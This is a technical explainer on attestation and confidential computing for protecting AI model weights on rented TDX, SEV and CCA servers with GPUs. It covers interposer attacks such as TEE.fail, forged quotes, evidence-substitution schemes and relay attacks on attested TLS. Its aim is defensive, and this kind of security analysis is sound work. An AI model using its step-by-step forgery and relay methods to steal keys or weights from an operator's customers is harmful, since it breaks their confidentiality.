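Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot:

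| Attack | Equipment | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer that only reads traffic; about the same cost as TEE.fail | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Access to SGX attestation keys; forged SGX evidence |
| Battering RAM | Interposer for under €50 that redirects memory accesses | SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Ability to read and write SGX-protected memory |
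| TEE.fail | Interposer and old logic analyser, for under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel's PCK; keys from programs running inside TEEs |

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret seed that its members share. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven reports that the new interposer bypassed the software fixes Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, the same team's 2024 attack.

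TEE.fail matters most for the rented server because it works on TDX and DDR5. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted the PCK from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate". With that key, they could certify their own attestation key without Intel's quoting enclave and sign any SGX or TDX evidence they chose, because both kinds of evidence depend on the one enclave that holds the PCK.

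One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate". A real attacker would put in the owner's approved measurements and the current nonce, and the forgery would then pass all eight checks on a TDX quote. The computer that sends the forgery doesn't need to support TDX or even have an Intel processor. The attacker also doesn't need to get near the server the owner believes it is renting, because one suitable machine in the attacker's own building is enough to supply a key.

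Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a technician with a few minutes alone in a server room, but not for a hosting company or someone attacking their own machine. Published times for the attack range from three to about fifteen minutes.

Chuang and colleagues also took keys directly from programs. They extracted a private key from Secret Network's enclave and used it to get the network's master key, without using the PCK. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's feature for hiding a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor does not hide it from someone watching the memory bus. A hosting company that attacked a server it rented out might therefore obtain the customer's secrets even if every piece of evidence was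 genuine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts comparable secrets from AMD EPYC Milan processors. The attack runs the attacker's code on AMD's security processor, then exploits weak access controls to read the seed of the key that signs SEV-SNP evidence. Because that key depends on the firmware version, someone with the seed could presumably compute the key for any version, including one that the machine is not running. The result does not carry over to TDX or CCA, but it shows that physical security does not always protect a chip's root secret.

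### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD both treat these physical attacks as outside their threat models. Intel (2025) says, as it did in a 2021 paper, that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access. It does not plan to issue a CVE (a public vulnerability identifier) for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD does not plan any mitigations.

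The vendors' position affects how the owner should read a verification result. Intel raises the expected patch level when there is a fix to install. TEE.fail has no fix, so processors vulnerable to it can still receive an "UpToDate" result.

KU Leuven's researchers see the risk differently, pointing out that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access to a server, and that the attack leaves no trace. Chuang and colleagues add that many services use TEEs so that their users don't have to trust the operator. Intel's position is at least consistent, because it published the limits years before the attacks. But the model owner wants protection from the hosting company, which has physical access to the servers. For that owner, excluding physical attacks removes a large part of what confidential computing seemed to offer.

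### Revoking stolen keys

Intel can revoke the certificate of a platform whose key has leaked. The TEE.fail researchers made a bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine SGX attestation key. Intel updated its revocation lists and announced that the bot's quotes should now fail. But the sample verifier that the researchers supplied with the bot included an old copy of the list, so it would continue to accept them. Any verifier that caches the list has the same problem until it downloads a new one.

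Revocation helps against a stolen key only if someone notices the theft. The researchers announced theirs, but a criminal or an intelligence agency would keep quiet and would probably use the key sparingly to avoid attention.

A thief could also extract the PCK from a CPU months or years before a data centre installs it second-hand, a case that Elod raises in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum. Locking the server room afterwards would not help. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a platform's attestation data when they deploy it, using a facility such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. The reset would have to replace the secrets that the thief could have copied, and verifiers would have to refuse the old certificate.

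### Proving who has the machine

Ordinary evidence does not include a machine's location or operator. But a stolen PCK still comes with a certificate that identifies one chip and that the thief can't alter without Intel's signing key, and several proposals use this fact.

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the identifier of each CPU it operates and signs a certificate containing it. For TDX, the identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID in the PCK certificate. For CCA, it is the Instance ID in the platform token. The verifier first checks the evidence in the normal way, then compares the CPU's identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker who has extracted a PCK from a machine at home can forge every measurement in the quote, but the PCK certificate still identifies that machine, and the organisation never signed a certificate for it.

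The extra check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on TDX. No production CCA hardware was available in September 2026, so Sakurai tested the CCA version in an emulator, and nobody has tried a memory-bus attack on a production CCA chip.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a statement, signed by the platform's owner or operator rather than Intel, that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. It uses a different identifier, the Platform Instance Identity, which a factory reset replaces, so an old endorsement should stop working if the owner resets the machine before selling it. If the owner forgets, the expiry date is the main safeguard. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but the default in Intel's software is five years.

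This approach is still new. Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum, announced that the first release of Intel's generator could extract the identifiers from certificates, quotes and platform records. Signing endorsements for a whole fleet and getting verifiers to require them will take more work.

All these schemes move trust to whoever signs for the machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain and attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the aim as making existing trust in the data centre explicit. An endorsement signed by the hosting company can therefore stop a stranger from posing as that company, but can't stop the company from attacking its own server. An owner who follows ANSSI's advice to choose a trusted company can use the endorsement to check that the evidence comes from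 one of that company's machines.

### Changing the hardware

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors. Intel recommends an integrity-protection mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks that redirect memory accesses, such as Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that this mode stops an interposer that only reads memory. Integrity checks would detect altered data but would not hide repeated ciphertexts.

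A lasting fix would have to encrypt the same data at the same address differently each time, across terabytes of memory and at an acceptable speed. Chuang and colleagues leave this to further research and expect memory-bus attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

CCA chips could be better or worse, because Arm leaves the choice of memory protection to the chip maker. Where a chip keeps its keys will also matter. TEE.fail could reach Intel's PCK because the enclave that uses it works in ordinary memory. In CCA, the CPAK belongs to the HES, a separate subsystem that may never expose it to the memory bus. The RAK seems more exposed in designs that give it to the RMM. Having the HES sign for the RMM instead might protect the RAK from an interposer as well as from software bugs. These points about CCA's keys are inferences from the design, so an owner considering CCA should ask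 the chip maker where each private key is while in use.

### Do separate roots of trust contain the damage?

TDX evidence provides little separation between layers. The CPU, the TDX module and the quoting enclave do different jobs, but a remote verifier relies on a single chain of signatures, so an attacker who has the PCK can forge everything below it in the chain. CCA signs the platform's claims and the Realm's claims with separate keys. An attacker who has only the Realm key (RAK) can't alter the platform's claims, but one who has the platform key (CPAK) can forge both tokens, because the verifier's trust in the RAK depends on the CPAK's signature.

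TEE.fail did not break NVIDIA's root of trust for its GPUs. The researchers took genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own alongside forged TDX evidence. A notebook server and a front end for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs do not bind their reports to a particular VM. The verifier therefore relies on software in the confidential VM to collect evidence from the right GPUs, and on the TDX quote to attest to that software. If the quote is forged, genuine GPU evidence proves only that some genuine GPU produced it, and that GPU may be in another computer.

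Another proposal adds a TPM as a second root of trust. In Data Center Execution Assurance, the protocol in *Proof of Cloud*, the Trust Domain puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its quote, and the verifier also checks evidence from that TPM. Flashbots' account of the protocol assumes that the CPU's root of trust is sound. If it is, the hash stops an attacker from combining a genuine quote from one machine with TPM evidence from another. But an attacker with a stolen PCK can write any hash into the quote. They could apparently rent an honest server, copy the hash of its TPM's key into a forged quote, and fill in measurements to match.

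A separate TPM chip also has its own bus, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) deals with interposers between the TPM and the CPU. Even if the TPM's keys stay secret, its evidence limits the damage from the theft only if it also identifies the CPU in the same machine. The verifier could then compare that identity with the CPU identifier in the PCK certificate, which Intel signed and the thief can't change.

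## Combining evidence from a CPU, its GPUs and a TPM

A TDX quote or CCA token describes the CPU's side of the rented server, but most of the model's computation happens on the GPUs. A confidential VM can encrypt data before passing it to a disk or network card, because those devices only store or move it. But a GPU has to compute on the weights, so the code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while it works, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

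The owner of the weights therefore needs evidence from all eight GPUs as well as from the CPU. Each GPU has its own root of trust and its own keys, backed by a different vendor from the CPU's. The owner has to check every piece of evidence and then establish that all the pieces come from the same system.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. By their account, NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU at the factory, and only one security processor on the chip can use it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which the identity key certifies. A verifier in the confidential VM checks the GPU like this:

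1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the GPU's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It requests a report and checks the signature. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.
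4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is the same for a single Blackwell GPU, such as a B200. NVIDIA also runs the services that verify reports, supply reference values and report revoked certificates, so the owner depends on NVIDIA for the GPU much as they depend on Intel for the CPU.

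Confidential mode also blocks most of the host's access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues read every four-byte field in a 16-megabyte window of control registers on two H100s. With the mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned data, meaning a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned data. NVIDIA has not documented what those fields do, and the researchers asked it why they must stay readable.

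Other parts of a server can attest too, including NVLink 6 switches and several NVIDIA network devices, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. If the GPUs exchange unencrypted data through a switch, the owner also needs evidence from the switch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a TDX server that encrypts the links between GPUs, so its switches should carry only ciphertext.

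### Admitting a device to a confidential VM

A device normally can't read a confidential VM's private memory. To send data to the GPU, the driver in the VM opens a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret, with separate keys for different tasks and transfer directions. The VM encrypts data with one of these keys and copies it to a "bounce buffer" in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The GPU then fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

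Bounce buffers work on existing hardware, but the extra copying and encryption take time. Intel calls them a "stepping stone" to direct access. The newer method uses the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard from the group that maintains PCI. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's version, Trusted I/O:

1. The device authenticates itself to the VM over SPDM, and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them.
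2. The VM checks the device's identity and firmware.
3. The platform binds the device to the VM. The IOMMU, which controls devices' access to memory, then lets it read and write the VM's private memory directly.

Intel's equivalent is TDX Connect. Arm's is device assignment, in which the Realm Management Monitor manages the device for the Realm.

Much of the hardware for TDX Connect is already on sale. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support it and that NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell. Intel also lists Xeon 6 as the host processor in NVIDIA's DGX B300. The software has taken longer. Intel expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, but in September 2026 it was still publishing a new interface for a simplified version of TDX Connect. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential VMs, still describes bounce buffers for NVIDIA GPUs. Alibaba Cloud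 documents a service that sends only ciphertext between the CPU and GPU, using keys agreed over SPDM.

An owner renting a TDX server in late 2026 should therefore assume it uses bounce buffers unless the provider shows otherwise. Device assignment on CCA is further from production use, since Sakurai found no production CCA hardware in September 2026.

Bounce buffers are slower but not obviously less safe, because only ciphertext is exposed to the host. With either method, software in the VM checks whether a GPU is acceptable, so a remote owner has to know what that software checked.

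### Who appraises the GPUs' evidence

The March 2026 taxonomy by Richardson and colleagues sorts composite attesters into numbered classes. Four of these classes differ in who compares the GPU's measurements with reference values. In all four, the confidential VM can act as the lead attester.

| Class | What happens to a GPU's evidence | Whose verdict on the GPU the owner relies on |
|---|---|---|
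| 1 | The VM relays it unchanged | The owner's own verifier |
| 2 | A verifier inside the lead attester appraises it | That verifier, including its policy and reference values |
| 3B | The main verifier sends it to a component verifier | The component verifier, as reported by the main one |
| 3P | The VM gets a signed result from a component verifier and includes it in its own evidence | The component verifier |

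Relaying the evidence unchanged requires the least trust in other people's verdicts. A compromised VM can't alter a GPU's report without breaking the signature, though it can leave a report out or substitute one from another GPU. The owner's verifier must parse both Intel's and NVIDIA's formats, and still needs reference values from both companies. C8s does this, using one service to check the CPU's and GPUs' evidence together.

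Appraising GPU evidence inside the lead attester lets the VM refuse a bad GPU before sending it anything. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that runs there. This is a form of stacked attestation, so the VM's measurements have to cover the verifier's code and policy. Richardson and colleagues point out that checking a signature does not by itself count as appraisal. A VM could correctly report that all eight signatures were valid without comparing any measurements.

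Intel's verifier service is an example of class 3B. Intel's guide to GPU attestation (Intel, 2026) describes a client program that collects a TDX quote and the reports of up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, and returns one token with both sets of claims. Intel's sample token includes NVIDIA's claims but not NVIDIA's signature, so the owner relies on Intel to have checked that signature and copied the claims correctly.

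This arrangement also needs both Intel's and NVIDIA's services to be running. If NVIDIA's is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel offers a local verifier for the GPU reports, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

Class 3P is also stacked, but the VM chooses an outside verifier. If the owner doesn't check who signed the result, a compromised VM could use a verifier that the attacker runs.

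Several verifiers can also mean several nonces. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the first verifier could sign one nonce for all of them to use, or that each could issue its own. They label the link between the collected pieces of evidence "Binding=?" in their diagrams and describe it as unspecified in their notes. Choosing a class therefore determines which verifier judges each GPU, but does not show that the GPU belongs to the VM.

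### Hierarchical and cascaded verifiers

Sharing the work among several verifiers requires dividing the evidence and combining the results. The May 2026 draft by Deshpande and colleagues describes two main patterns. In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier communicates with all the others. In the cascaded pattern, the verifiers form a chain, and the combined result travels back along it to the first one.

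| | Hierarchical | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| Route of the evidence | Lead verifier splits it and sends each part to a component verifier | Each verifier checks its part, then passes everything to the next, with the results so far |
| Who sees all the evidence | Lead verifier | Every verifier in the chain |
| Who checks freshness | Lead verifier | First verifier |
| Whom the relying party must trust | Lead verifier, and through it the component verifiers | Every verifier in the chain |
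| What a compromised verifier can do | A lead verifier can approve a bad machine or leak evidence; a component verifier can lie about its component | Any verifier can insert false results, drop evidence or leak it |

In a cascade, the rented server's evidence might go first to Intel and then to NVIDIA, which would receive the TDX quote as well as the reports from its GPUs. In a hierarchy, NVIDIA would receive only the GPU reports, as it does from Intel's service.

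Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, while a cascade is only as secure as its least secure verifier. They recommend that each verifier sign its own results so that a later one can't change them unnoticed. Signing protects a result in transit but doesn't help if the signer was dishonest.

A hierarchy seems better for this owner, who can run the lead verifier and send only the GPU reports to NVIDIA. The owner's verifier can then check what neither vendor can, such as whether there are eight GPUs and whether they belong to this VM. A cascade might suit companies that already trust one another and have no obvious leader. The draft also allows hybrids, in which one member of a chain leads its own group.

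### Nine valid signatures from two machines

Suppose the hosting company has two servers. Server A runs the owner's approved VM, but its eight GPUs have old firmware with a known flaw. Server B has eight healthy GPUs. The VM relays the GPUs' evidence unchanged and leaves all the checking to the owner.

1. The owner's verifier sends a nonce, *n*.
2. The VM on server A puts *n* in REPORTDATA and gets a TDX quote. It also requests eight GPU reports containing *n*.
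3. The VM sends all nine items over the network, which the host controls.
4. The host passes *n* to server B, gets eight reports from the healthy GPUs, and substitutes them for server A's.

Without the host forging anything, the verifier finds nine valid signatures, nine correct nonces and only approved measurements. If the owner releases the key, the VM decrypts the weights and sends them to the flawed GPUs on server A.

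The VM can prevent this substitution by collecting the GPU reports, *R*₁ to *R*₈, before it requests the quote. It then sets

REPORTDATA = SHA512(*n* ‖ *R*₁ ‖ … ‖ *R*₈)

SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, exactly the size of the field. If the host replaces a report, the hash no longer matches, and the host can't change REPORTDATA without breaking the quote's signature. (An encrypted connection that ends inside the VM would also stop the substitution, provided the owner could tell where it ended.)

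The hash shows that the software in the VM selected those eight reports, but not that the VM uses the eight GPUs that signed them. A report could come from a GPU elsewhere, because Intel says the GPU in its scheme may be "local or remote". The VM's software therefore has to confirm that the GPU that signed each report is the one at the other end of the corresponding SPDM session. The owner can rely on that check only if the measurements in the quote cover the software that performs it.

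| Binding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same nonce in all nine items | All nine are recent | The host can forward a nonce to any machine |
| Hash of the GPU reports in REPORTDATA | The VM's software selected these reports | Whether the VM uses those GPUs |
| Measured software that matches each report to an SPDM session | The VM's encrypted channels end at the attested GPUs | Bugs in that software |
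| Admission through TDISP | Only devices the VM has accepted can reach its private memory | Whether the VM applied the owner's policy |
| Signed inventory of the server's CPU and GPUs | The signer listed these parts together | Later changes, and the signer's honesty |

Matching reports to sessions is the most useful of these to the model owner, who mainly needs to know that the VM encrypts the weights for an approved GPU. It does not strictly prove that the parts share a machine, but even if the GPU were in a different machine, the host would still see only ciphertext. If an attacker can forge the CPU's quote, as TEE.fail demonstrated, all the bindings that depend on the VM's software fail.

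*PRA-TLS* (2026) directly tests whether two TEEs share a machine. Two TEEs on one machine can derive the same secret key, so one encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. A TEE on a different machine derives a different key and can't decrypt the nonce. A GPU has its own secrets and can't derive the CPU's key, so this test can link parts of the CPU's evidence to each other but can't link the GPUs to the CPU.

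An owner could easily miss the problem in the sample composite token from Intel's documentation. The TDX claims include a nonce and a public key but no GPU identifiers, and the GPU claims include no VM identifier. The two parts don't have the same nonce. The overall GPU result is "true" while the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", so a key server that read only the GPU result would accept a platform with missing fixes.

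Intel's sample policies check every GPU in the token, but none counts the GPUs. A token with one healthy GPU would satisfy most of them, even if the VM was using seven others. The owner should require exactly eight entries, each with a different device identifier, so that the host can't omit a bad GPU or submit a good one twice.

### The CENSUS study on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tried to join the two kinds of evidence on a real cloud service. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports tests on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Intel's composite attestation did not work there "due to compatibility issues", so the researchers linked the evidence themselves:

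1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the VM.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate. It gets a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA.
3. The client checks the quote, its measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The program generates a second nonce, attests the GPU through NVIDIA's service, and returns NVIDIA's signed token.
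6. The client checks the token and uploads its workload over the same kind of connection.

The certificate connects the GPU's token to the VM in the quote, because the client receives the token from a program that holds the certificate's private key. An outsider can't substitute another token in transit. But the program in the VM chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client has to trust that program not to return an old result. The client could avoid this by supplying the GPU's nonce as well.

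Most importantly for the owner, the GPU's report covers its VBIOS, hardware fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or its encryption even while the GPU's report correctly showed approved firmware. The owner therefore has to verify the driver through the CPU's evidence. CENSUS suggests using Linux tools such as dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash, or the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures files as the system uses them.

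CENSUS also tried to reproduce the CPU's reference values. It matched RTMR1 exactly and could reproduce MRTD with Google's tool. The MRTD match did not show what the firmware did, because Google did not publish the firmware's source code. CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the expected hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module.

CENSUS also says that Intel can derive a platform's private PCK and could therefore sign a false quote, though the researchers consider this unlikely. They found and reported a non-malicious bug in Intel's verifier service. They advise clients to compare the service's token with the original quote, because a client that relies on the token alone is trusting the service instead of the hardware.

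Some of the problems were typical of early-access machines. A GPU driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM's kernel, and the researchers couldn't divide a GPU into isolated parts for different customers.

It is unclear whether composite attestation now works on Google Cloud. Intel's June 2026 guide says the service supports GPUs from "certain" cloud providers but doesn't name the providers. An owner who plans to use it on Google Cloud should test it first. Fixing the service would still leave a gap in the evidence, because the GPU doesn't measure the driver that controls it from the VM.

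### A TPM as a second witness

Evidence from the CPU and GPUs covers different parts of the server. A TPM can add a second source of evidence about a part that the CPU already covers. Richardson and colleagues call this use of a TPM class 4, in which two attesting environments collect claims about the same target. One environment can sign evidence that includes the other's.

Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind, which they describe in *CCxTrust*. The CPU's TEE measures the confidential VM at launch. The TPM measures the host's software beforehand and the VM's workloads while they run, so it covers code that a launch measurement misses. The researchers also wanted a root of trust that the customer could control, because the CPU's root belongs to the manufacturer.

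To stop an attacker from splicing together reports from two machines, *CCxTrust* puts one report inside the other, in either of two ways:

- The TPM signs a quote that includes the TEE's report. This requires a new TPM command, which the researchers added to Microsoft's reference software.
- The TEE's report includes the TPM's quote, for example in the field for data from the VM. On TDX, a hash of the quote would fit in REPORTDATA.

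Producing the combined report took 19 milliseconds, 24% less than producing separate reports for the TEE (10 milliseconds) and the TPM (15 milliseconds). Verification took 16 milliseconds instead of 18, or 11% less. The researchers took their baseline from AMD SEV-SNP and a virtual TPM, so the figures may not apply to TDX or a physical TPM. They also report a 16.47% slowdown for their "confidential TPM", but the comparison is with a standard TPM in the abstract and a fully virtual one in the evaluation.

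Putting one report inside another prevents anyone from separating them later, but the two may have come from different machines. Richardson and colleagues warn that the second environment can become a "signing fool" if it signs whatever it receives. They say it must verify the first environment's signature, possibly with a credential stored on the machine.

In *CCxTrust*, the TPM command takes the TEE's report as input, and the remote verifier checks the TEE's signature afterwards, which catches a forged report. But if the host gives server A's TPM a genuine report from server B, both signatures are valid even though the combined evidence comes from two machines. Checking that the report came from a genuine AMD processor would not catch this either. The TPM or the verifier must be able to match each processor to its TPM.

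In Shang and colleagues' scheme, the owner's certificate authority registers both the TEE and the TPM, so its records could show which TPM is paired with which TEE. The scheme then depends on the authority registering the right parts together. The formal proof covers the issuing of certificates and tokens and the integrity of token contents, but none of its three theorems covers whether the TPM and the CPU are in the same machine.

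Cloud customers are more likely to get a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like a TPM chip. If the host runs it outside the confidential VM, the host can make it sign anything. If it runs in a protected part of the confidential VM, the host can't easily interfere, but the virtual TPM then depends on the same CPU as the rest of the VM, so it isn't an independent check on that CPU. It can still add measurements of software that loads later.

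A Cloud Native Computing Foundation article describes a way to connect a virtual TPM to a physical one. The virtual TPM runs in a protected partition of the VM and creates a signing key. The physical TPM and a certificate authority then certify that key, which gives the verifier a chain that does not end with the CPU's manufacturer. The system was in production on Hygon's CSV processors, and support for TDX and SEV-SNP was still in development.

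The certificate request passes through the hypervisor, so here too the physical TPM could sign whatever the host submits. The host could obtain a certificate for a key of its own unless the physical TPM or the authority confirms that the key belongs to a virtual TPM in a protected partition. The CPU's evidence could provide that confirmation, but the virtual TPM's certificate would then depend on the CPU after all.

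## Tying the evidence to the connection

Valid evidence from a genuine machine does not show that this machine is at the other end of the connection. Suppose every check so far has passed, so the owner knows that a genuine machine is running the approved VM and that the VM has selected eight approved GPUs. The weights key still has to travel over a network connection, and the hosting company controls the network inside its building. The company could answer the connection with an ordinary server, fetch real evidence from the confidential VM next to it, and pass that evidence to the owner.

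Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, normally protects such a connection. Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation. In 2026, researchers reported that every design they tested that performs attestation during TLS's opening exchange let an attacker relay evidence in this way.

### The TLS handshake and three times to attest

In the opening exchange, or handshake, the two sides agree on encryption keys. Here the client is the owner's program, which holds the weights key, and the server is the confidential VM. A TLS 1.3 handshake works like this:

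1. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends a ClientHello message containing a nonce and the value *g*ˣ.
2. The VM picks a secret number *y* and replies with a ServerHello containing *g*ʸ. Both sides can now calculate the same secret, *g*ˣʸ, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake with keys derived from it.
3. The VM sends a certificate with its public key, then a CertificateVerify message, in which it signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
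4. Each side sends a Finished message, a keyed checksum of the handshake.
5. The two sides switch to new keys for application data, such as the weights key.

With toy numbers, let *g* be 5, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If *x* is 7, the client sends 17. If *y* is 3, the VM sends 10. The client raises 10 to the power 7, the VM raises 17 to the power 3, and both get 14. An eavesdropper sees only 17 and 10. (With real numbers, hundreds of digits long or the equivalent on an elliptic curve, nobody knows a practical way to get the secret from those two values.)

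The VM therefore has two private keys. It uses *y* for one connection and then discards it. It uses the certificate's private key only to sign, and that key may last for one connection or for months.

Sardar classifies designs by when the attester signs its claims:

- **Before the handshake:** the VM prepares evidence in advance, typically inside its certificate. TLS itself does not change, but certificate authorities or similar bodies may have to.
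- **During the handshake:** the VM produces evidence after the ClientHello and sends it in a handshake message. This requires invasive changes to TLS.
- **After the handshake:** the client asks for evidence over the finished connection. This requires neither kind of change, although all three approaches need some work in the software above TLS.

### Where the binding value goes

To tie evidence to a connection, the VM puts a value from that connection into a field that the hardware will sign:

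| Evidence | Field | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | Quoting enclave's signature |
| CCA token, delegated mode | Realm nonce, 64 bytes | Signature by the RAK, whose hash is in the platform token |
| CCA token, direct mode | Realm nonce, 64 bytes | Platform token's signature, which covers a hash of the Realm's claims |

Neither Intel's hardware nor Arm's interprets these 64 bytes. Whether they tie the evidence to the connection depends on the software in the VM and on the client that checks them.

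Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs, shows how a product does this. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe its design as of early 2026. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce in the ClientHello. For each connection, the VM generates a new key pair for its certificate and requests evidence containing

SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

which is exactly 64 bytes long. The VM puts the evidence in the certificate. The client recalculates the hash from the certificate's public key and its own nonce, checks that it matches, and then checks the measurements. An outsider can't replay old evidence or substitute a certificate with a different key. But the hash contains nothing from the secret that the two sides have just agreed on.

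### Seven binding values and three levels

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet used ProVerif to test seven values that a VM might put in this field. Their model is meant to cover any TEE, including TDX and CCA. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the values and the systems that use them:

| | Binding value | Used in |
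|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in its original design |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| 3 | Early exporter | None listed |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | None listed |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
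| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | Revision 06 of an IETF proposal, since withdrawn |

The entry for Meta's original design comes from Sardar's April slides, which list the IETF revision under value 5 instead. An exporter is a TLS function that derives an extra value from the connection for other software to use. The early exporter is available right after the ClientHello, before the two sides share a secret. In the handshakes the researchers modelled, anyone who has seen the ClientHello can calculate the early exporter's value.

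The researchers define three levels of binding, according to which secret the evidence is tied to:

| Level | Secret | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret *g*ˣʸ | The two sides' key shares |
| 2 | Client's handshake traffic secret | The shared secret and the full ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application traffic secret | The shared secret and every message up to the server's Finished |

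At each level, the test is a correlation property. For any evidence *E* and any secrets *s* and *t*:

client accepts *E* with secret *s*, and VM produced *E* with secret *t* → *s* = *t*

If both sides associate the same evidence with a connection, they must be using the same connection. Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Only the third secret protects the weights key in transit, because the client's handshake secret encrypts just the client's part of the handshake.

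ProVerif found an attack on all seven values. Miladinovic and colleagues, whose product was among those that failed, report that none of the mechanisms tested reached even level 1.

The model covers handshakes in which only the server authenticates itself and the two sides share no key in advance. These limits matter less for an attack than for a proof of security, because one working attack is enough to show a flaw. Sardar and colleagues have published their ProVerif files but not their exploit code. They report that several IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own formal models and a working exploit.

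### How a relay works

The simplest case is a design whose evidence contains only a nonce, such as value 1 or 2. With the toy numbers, the relay works like this:

1. The client sends its nonce *n* and the number 17. The host intercepts the message.
2. The host opens its own connection to the genuine VM and passes on *n*.
3. The VM puts *n* in REPORTDATA, gets a quote and returns it to the host.
4. The host picks its own secret number, 9, and replies to the client with 11, a certificate it has just made, and the VM's quote.
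5. The client finds a valid quote with the right nonce and approved measurements. It now shares the secret 7 with the host, and sends the weights key.

The host decrypts the weights key. It can forward the client's requests to the genuine VM and return the answers, so the service seems to work normally. The host has not broken any TEE or stolen any key.

Adding the early exporter does not help much. On TDX, the host could forward the whole ClientHello unchanged, so that the VM calculates the right value, and then copy the quote as it comes back through its quoting service.

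A design that includes the public key, such as value 4, 6 or 7, is harder to attack. In step 4, the host has to present the public key named in the evidence and sign the handshake with the matching private key. If it has a copy of the private key, it can sign a handshake that contains its own number, 11. Every check then passes even though the VM never agreed to the secret 7, because the signature covers the number 11 and the evidence covers only the public key.

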